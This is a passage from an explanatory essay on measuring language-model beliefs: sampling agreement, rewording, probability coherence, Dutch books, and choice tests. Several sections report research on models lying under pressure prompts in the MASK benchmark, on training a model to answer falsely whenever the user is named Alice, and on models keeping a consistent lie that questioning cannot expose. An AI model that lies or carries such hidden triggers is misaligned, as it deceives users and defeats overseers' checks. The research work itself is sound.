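Measuring the states is a separate problem, because a model assigns output probabilities to tokens rather than to the propositions that beliefs are about. Suppose a model asked whether David Fincher directed Fight Club gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70, "Sure" 0.10, "Probably" 0.12, "No" 0.05 and irrelevant tokens 0.03. Counting only "Yes" gives a confidence of 0.70. Adding "Sure" gives 0.80, and dividing that by the combined probability of "Yes", "Sure" and "No" gives 0.94. None of these methods accounts for "Probably", which itself expresses a degree of confidence, and Keeling and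 Street see no obvious way to combine that degree with the token's probability.

### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) looks for a pattern in a model's internal states that marks sentences as true or false, and proposes four standards the pattern should meet before anyone calls it a belief. A pattern can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

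| Standard | What it requires | What agreement on one prompt contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The pattern is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Agreement often tracks correctness, but not for repeated errors |
| Coherence | Rewording leaves the belief unchanged, negation reverses it, and probabilities add up | Nothing |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the pattern works across subjects | Counting works on most subjects, but its link to truth varies |
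| Use | The model relies on the pattern to produce its output | No direct evidence |

Accuracy is one of the signals because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. It can't be enough alone, because other properties correlate with truth in any set of test sentences. For example, many of the true sentences would also be ones that most Westerners believe.

Sample agreement can look coherent without passing any test. The shares of the different answers to one question always add up to 100%, because each sample is counted under exactly one answer. This would be true even for a model that gave contradictory answers to the next question.

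Agreement among samples also can't meet the standard of use by itself. Each sample is a separate run, so the model has no access to the other 19 answers when it writes the twentieth. At best, the agreement reflects an internal state that the model does use.

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model because they doubt that its behaviour provides enough evidence of its beliefs. People reveal their beliefs by betting, but a model can't collect winnings, and money may not affect its choices. Later experiments in which models make choices suggest that this doubt was too pessimistic, though the choices need careful interpretation.

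### What resampling leaves fixed

All samples from one prompt share its wording, instructions, worked examples and order of options, and any of these can push them all toward the same answer.

Suppose a researcher writes ten wordings of the same question. On six of them, a model answers 1962 in 95% of samples and 1964 in the rest, and on the other four the shares are reversed. Each wording has an entropy of 0.20 nats, so the model looks nearly certain on any one of them. Pooling all ten gives 59% for 1962 and an entropy of 0.68 nats. The difference of 0.48 nats comes from disagreement between wordings, which taking more samples from a single wording would not reveal.

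The pooled 59% depends on which ten versions the researcher wrote, just as the 95% depends on choosing one, so neither is automatically the model's degree of belief.

### Rewording the question

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five wordings or layouts of the same tasks on small instruct models. One layout put the instruction and the list of labels before the text, then asked for the answer after it. This layout lowered accuracy on two tasks with short texts, sorting news by topic and judging sentiment, by 6 to 47 percentage points in all ten combinations of model and task. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on the news task fell from 75% to 28%. The layout had little effect on two sets of reasoning questions.

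A different answer after rewording can mean that the model misread the task, rather than that its beliefs changed. This may explain a 47-point drop in accuracy on news classification. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest, but didn't test, that a model may treat a short text separated from its instruction as something to continue rather than classify. Among ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, larger ones weren't reliably less sensitive to the prompt, but this may not hold for much larger models.

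Rewording a prompt can also change a model's confidence in the same answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) measures this by holding the answer fixed and computing the standard deviation of the model's confidence across equivalent prompts. Robustness is one minus the average standard deviation. An answer that gets confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 from three equivalent prompts has a robustness of about 0.76. Two other measures vary the answer instead. Stability is high if answers with the same meaning get similar confidence, and sensitivity is high if answers with different meanings get different confidence.

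A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows why sensitivity matters. They simulated questions of varying difficulty, each with ten possible answers, and a confidence score that depended only on how easy the question was. The score had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but its sensitivity was zero because right and wrong answers to the same question received the same score. In tests of five real methods on nine models, scores from methods with good calibration or ranking could still change with the prompt or fail to respond when the answer changed.

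When a model states 60% confidence in one answer, asking about the competing answer helps show what that number means. If the model also gives the competing answer 60%, the number may reflect the question rather than its confidence in either answer.

### Negations and implied facts

A model that believes a claim should reject its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier test of probes originally trained on sentences without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to 40–60%, even after the probes trained on other negated sentences. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. This was a failure of the probes, and the model's own answers to the same sentences might have been consistent.

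Asking about what a claim implies tests whether the claim affects a model's other answers. If a model believes that Paris is the capital of France, it should give directions to Paris when someone asks how to get to the French capital. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses indirect questions like this alongside direct ones, and reports that larger models' answers passed its consistency checks more often. A wrong answer to an indirect question is harder to interpret than a right one, because it may be a failure of recall. Models recall some facts only when a question follows the order of the source text.

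### Checking that probabilities add up

Stated probabilities can contradict one another even when every single one seems reasonable. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the chance that a patient had a condition, then for the same chance given an extra fact about the patient, and for the probability of that fact. These should satisfy

$$P(\theta \mid x) = \sum_j P(\theta \mid x, z_j)\,P(z_j \mid x)$$

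where *θ* is the condition, *x* the description of the patient, and *z<sub>j</sub>* the possible values of the extra fact. Suppose a model puts the risk at 30%. It also states that the patient has a 50% chance of being over 65, with a risk of 40% if so and 10% if not. The parts imply 25%, so the model has contradicted itself by five percentage points.

The models were typically much less consistent than a simple statistical model fitted to the true frequencies. No model was best on every dataset, and models that did better on this check were not more likely to act on the probabilities they stated.

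*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence in money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair by someone's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a share price will rise and a 50% chance that it won't, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the price rises and 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends $1.10 and gets back $1 whatever the price does.

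The researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B 14 related questions for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a day. The guaranteed profit from betting against its forecasts averaged 0.21% of the amount staked. It was at least 0.1% in 48 cases and at least 1% in six. Rounding could account for at most 0.005%, so the forecasts were incoherent, but usually not by much. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require perfect coherence, since people don't achieve it either, so a violation of this size wouldn't rule out belief.

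### Offering choices that depend on the belief

If a stated probability is a belief, it should also help explain what the model does. Yamin and colleagues gave four models patient descriptions in four medical tasks. In one conversation, they asked the model for the probability that the patient had a condition. In another, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

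Their first test is whether the stated probability contains everything relevant that the model used:

$$a \perp \theta \mid P_E(\theta \mid x)$$

Here *a* is the action and *P<sub>E</sub>* the stated probability. The formula means that, among patients with the same stated probability, the model's action gives no further information about who is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill and diagnoses the illness in 40 of them. If 18 of those 40 are ill but only 12 of the other 60, the model's choices contain information about who is ill that its stated probability does not.

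All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, by varying amounts. Knowing the action as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5–6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5, with wide margins of error. Part of this reduction may be due to noise. If a model's stated probability varies from one request to the next, an action chosen in a separate conversation can add information even when both reflect the same belief.

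The second test is whether choices shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises. It allows any set of values that would make the choices fit, so it doesn't assume that the model values any particular outcome. The choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations and went against it in one, Llama 4 Scout on children with fever. In the other six, the choices were compatible with the stated probabilities but didn't clearly follow them.

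Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its behaviour on those cases is indistinguishable from that of a roughly rational agent who holds the stated belief. They regard passing as a failure to disprove that the model holds the belief, not as proof that it does, because a capable model could misreport its probabilities and still pass.

A model's choices can also reveal a confidence threshold that nobody gave it. Kumaran and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, when allowed to decline multiple-choice questions, did so half the time at a confidence of about 77%. They calculated this confidence from the model's token probabilities, adjusted to match its accuracy. Confidence predicted the model's choices about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did.

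But a threshold depends on how the choice is framed as well as on the belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt called the action a bet, though their actions still varied systematically with an underlying degree of belief. A choice is therefore most informative when compared with the model's choices on other questions framed the same way.

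### Consistent answers that a model may not believe

Developers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. If the training works, Alice can ask for the capital of France 20 times and get the same wrong city every time. The semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for a sincere answer. Instructing a model to give a false answer can have the same effect, so low entropy doesn't show that a model believes its answer.

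To detect such cases, a researcher needs evidence of the model's belief from outside the situation that produces the false answer. The MASK benchmark collects this evidence for more than 1,500 examples. Each has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false.

Ren and colleagues also ask about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Consistent answers count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts this belief is a lie. If the neutral answers conflict, the model has no belief on the matter and can't lie about it. One category has no belief questions, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes, because the prompt itself supplies the facts.

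Across ten of the models tested, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The automated labels matched human labels on 86% of a sample of 150.

These scores are from early 2025. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini score high on MASK. Researchers can also raise a model's score by steering its internal states. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering raised the share of honest answers from Llama-3.3-70B from 54% to as much as 81%.

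### Is consistency enough for belief?

MASK's main score is the share of examples without a lie, so an example where the model has no consistent belief counts in its favour. Suppose two models each lie in half the cases where they have a consistent belief. If the first has such beliefs on 90% of the examples, it lies on 45% and scores 55%, while a second with beliefs on only 60% lies on 30% and scores 70%. Larger models have more consistent beliefs, which may explain some of the negative correlation between this score and computing power. A normalized score, preferred in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), avoids this flaw by counting only the cases where the model's knowledge can be identified.

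A deeper problem is that a model's answers to neutral questions can be consistent but insincere. If training has taught a model to deny something in every setting, it will give the same false answer to the neutral questions and the pressure prompt, and MASK will classify it as honest with an inaccurate belief. The indirect questions help only if the model fails to keep its answers to them consistent with the denial. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that questioning a model that is keeping up a lie may be unreliable for this reason.

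Smith and colleagues also doubt that every contradiction in MASK is a lie. In one example, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security incident from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer included stage directions about its posture and gaze before it assured the president that all was well. The model may have been playing a role, like an actor who speaks false lines without trying to deceive the audience. Smith and colleagues also had several Google models rate how plausible such prompts would be in real use. Most of the models rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users.

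Ren and colleagues tried to avoid obvious fiction, and they have evidence that models recognise their own lies. When they took GPT-4o out of its role and asked about its previous statement, its reports of having lied agreed with their labels in 84% of cases. This supports the claim that the model had stated something it didn't believe, but it doesn't show whether the model was lying or acting, because an actor would also admit afterwards that the lines were false.

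A prompt might even change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini give up that identity. In MASK's scenarios, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. Smith and colleagues think the Qwen prompt may really have changed Gemini's belief about itself, since asking it only to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If so, Gemini was sincere, and it would be a mistake to count its answer as a lie because it gave a different one in another context.

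### Eliciting beliefs without labels

Training a probe usually requires labels for which statements are true, but nobody has labels for what a model believes. Truth labels don't match the model's beliefs on questions where the model is mistaken, or on questions where people don't know the answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains this difficulty using a distinction from earlier work on eliciting latent knowledge. A "direct translator" reports what the model's internal states represent, whereas a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from the available evidence. Both give the same report whenever the judge is right, so we can't tell from the judge's labels which one training has produced.

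One response is to use coherence instead of labels that mark claims as true or false. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues searched a model's internal states for a direction that treats claims and their negations consistently. Herrmann and Levinstein object that many properties are coherent in this way, including "most Westerners believe this". They also report that the method was fragile when they tested it with rephrased sentences.

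*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a different approach, in which training prompts indicate how good the oversight is, from weak to strong. In use, the developer asks for the response suited to an ideal evaluator, hoping the model will use knowledge that ordinary evaluators couldn't have checked. This relies on the model extending the pattern to an evaluator absent from training. It might instead produce what a better-informed human would say, which is still a form of simulation.

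Role-play can test whether a signal reflects truth or something closer to acceptance. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses false statements that people of a past era believed. In the model's internal states, the direction that separated these from other false statements was nearly at right angles to the direction that separated true statements from false ones. A model can therefore represent whether a character would accept a claim separately from whether the claim is true. The paper includes the caveat that its truth probes may still track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

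A researcher can also test, without knowing any correct answers, whether a model's answers stay the same when questions are reworded, whether its stated probabilities would lead to guaranteed betting losses, and whether its choices follow those probabilities. Failing these checks is evidence against attributing a particular belief to the model, but passing them doesn't establish that it has one.

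### A worked case

Suppose we ask a model "When did the bridge open?" 20 times at temperature 1, and it answers 1962 in 19 samples and 1964 in one. When we ask once for its confidence in the answer 1962, it gives 60%. We then ask once, "Since what year has the bridge carried traffic?", and it answers 1964.

| Possible explanation | Next measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The single reworded sample was a rare draw | 20 samples of the new wording | Nearly all give 1962 |
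| The wordings ask different things | Separate questions about trains and cars | One year for trains and the other for cars |
| One wording triggers an answer the model otherwise rejects | Ten more wordings, and whether the bridge was open in 1963 | Nearly all the answers fit the same year |
| The model is unsure, but each wording tips it one way | The same ten wordings, and an option to decline | The wordings split between the years, and the model often declines |
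| The 60% is unreliable | 20 requests for confidence in each year | The numbers scatter, or are the same for both years |
| An instruction or role makes the model give one answer | The same questions without that instruction | The answer changes |

Sampling the new wording comes first because it takes little compute and could show that the 1964 answer arose by chance. Even if the wording made no difference, a single sample would give 1964 about 5% of the time. With 20 samples of the original question, the true share of 1962 could be between about 75% and 99.9%, so the chance of an answer other than 1962 could be as high as 25%.

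If the new wording gives 1964 in nearly all 20 samples, the next step is to check whether the two wordings mean the same thing. Trains may have started crossing the bridge in 1962 and cars in 1964. In that case, the two answers don't conflict, and the model may know both dates. Drawing more samples with either wording wouldn't show this.

If the wordings mean the same thing, the question about 1963 is the most useful, because "yes" fits 1962 and "no" fits 1964. The researcher should also ask whether the bridge was still closed in 1963, since some models tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. Replies that consistently favour 1962 would suggest that the second wording misled the model. If the replies conflict and the other wordings split, uncertainty is the better explanation, and the 60% may describe the model better than the 95% agreement did.

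Letting the model decline to answer can test that reading. If it declines this question about as often as others on which it states 60% confidence, its behaviour supports the stated number. If it answers as readily as on questions where it states 95%, it probably isn't using the stated number to decide whether to answer.

None of these results would rule out the possibility that the model has learned to give the same false answer everywhere. The researcher can remove known instructions and look for conflicts with implied facts, but would find none if the model kept all its other answers consistent with the false one.

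Until someone takes these measurements, a report can state that the model answered 1962 in 19 of 20 samples of one wording and 1964 in one sample of another, and that it stated 60% confidence when asked once. The report should include both wordings and the sampling settings. Averaging the agreement rate (0.95) and the stated confidence (0.60) gives 0.78, which may help rank this answer against others but hides the conflict between the two numbers. The report shouldn't state that the model believes 1962, that it is 60% sure or that it lied. A user who needs the date can treat 1962 as provisional and look it up.
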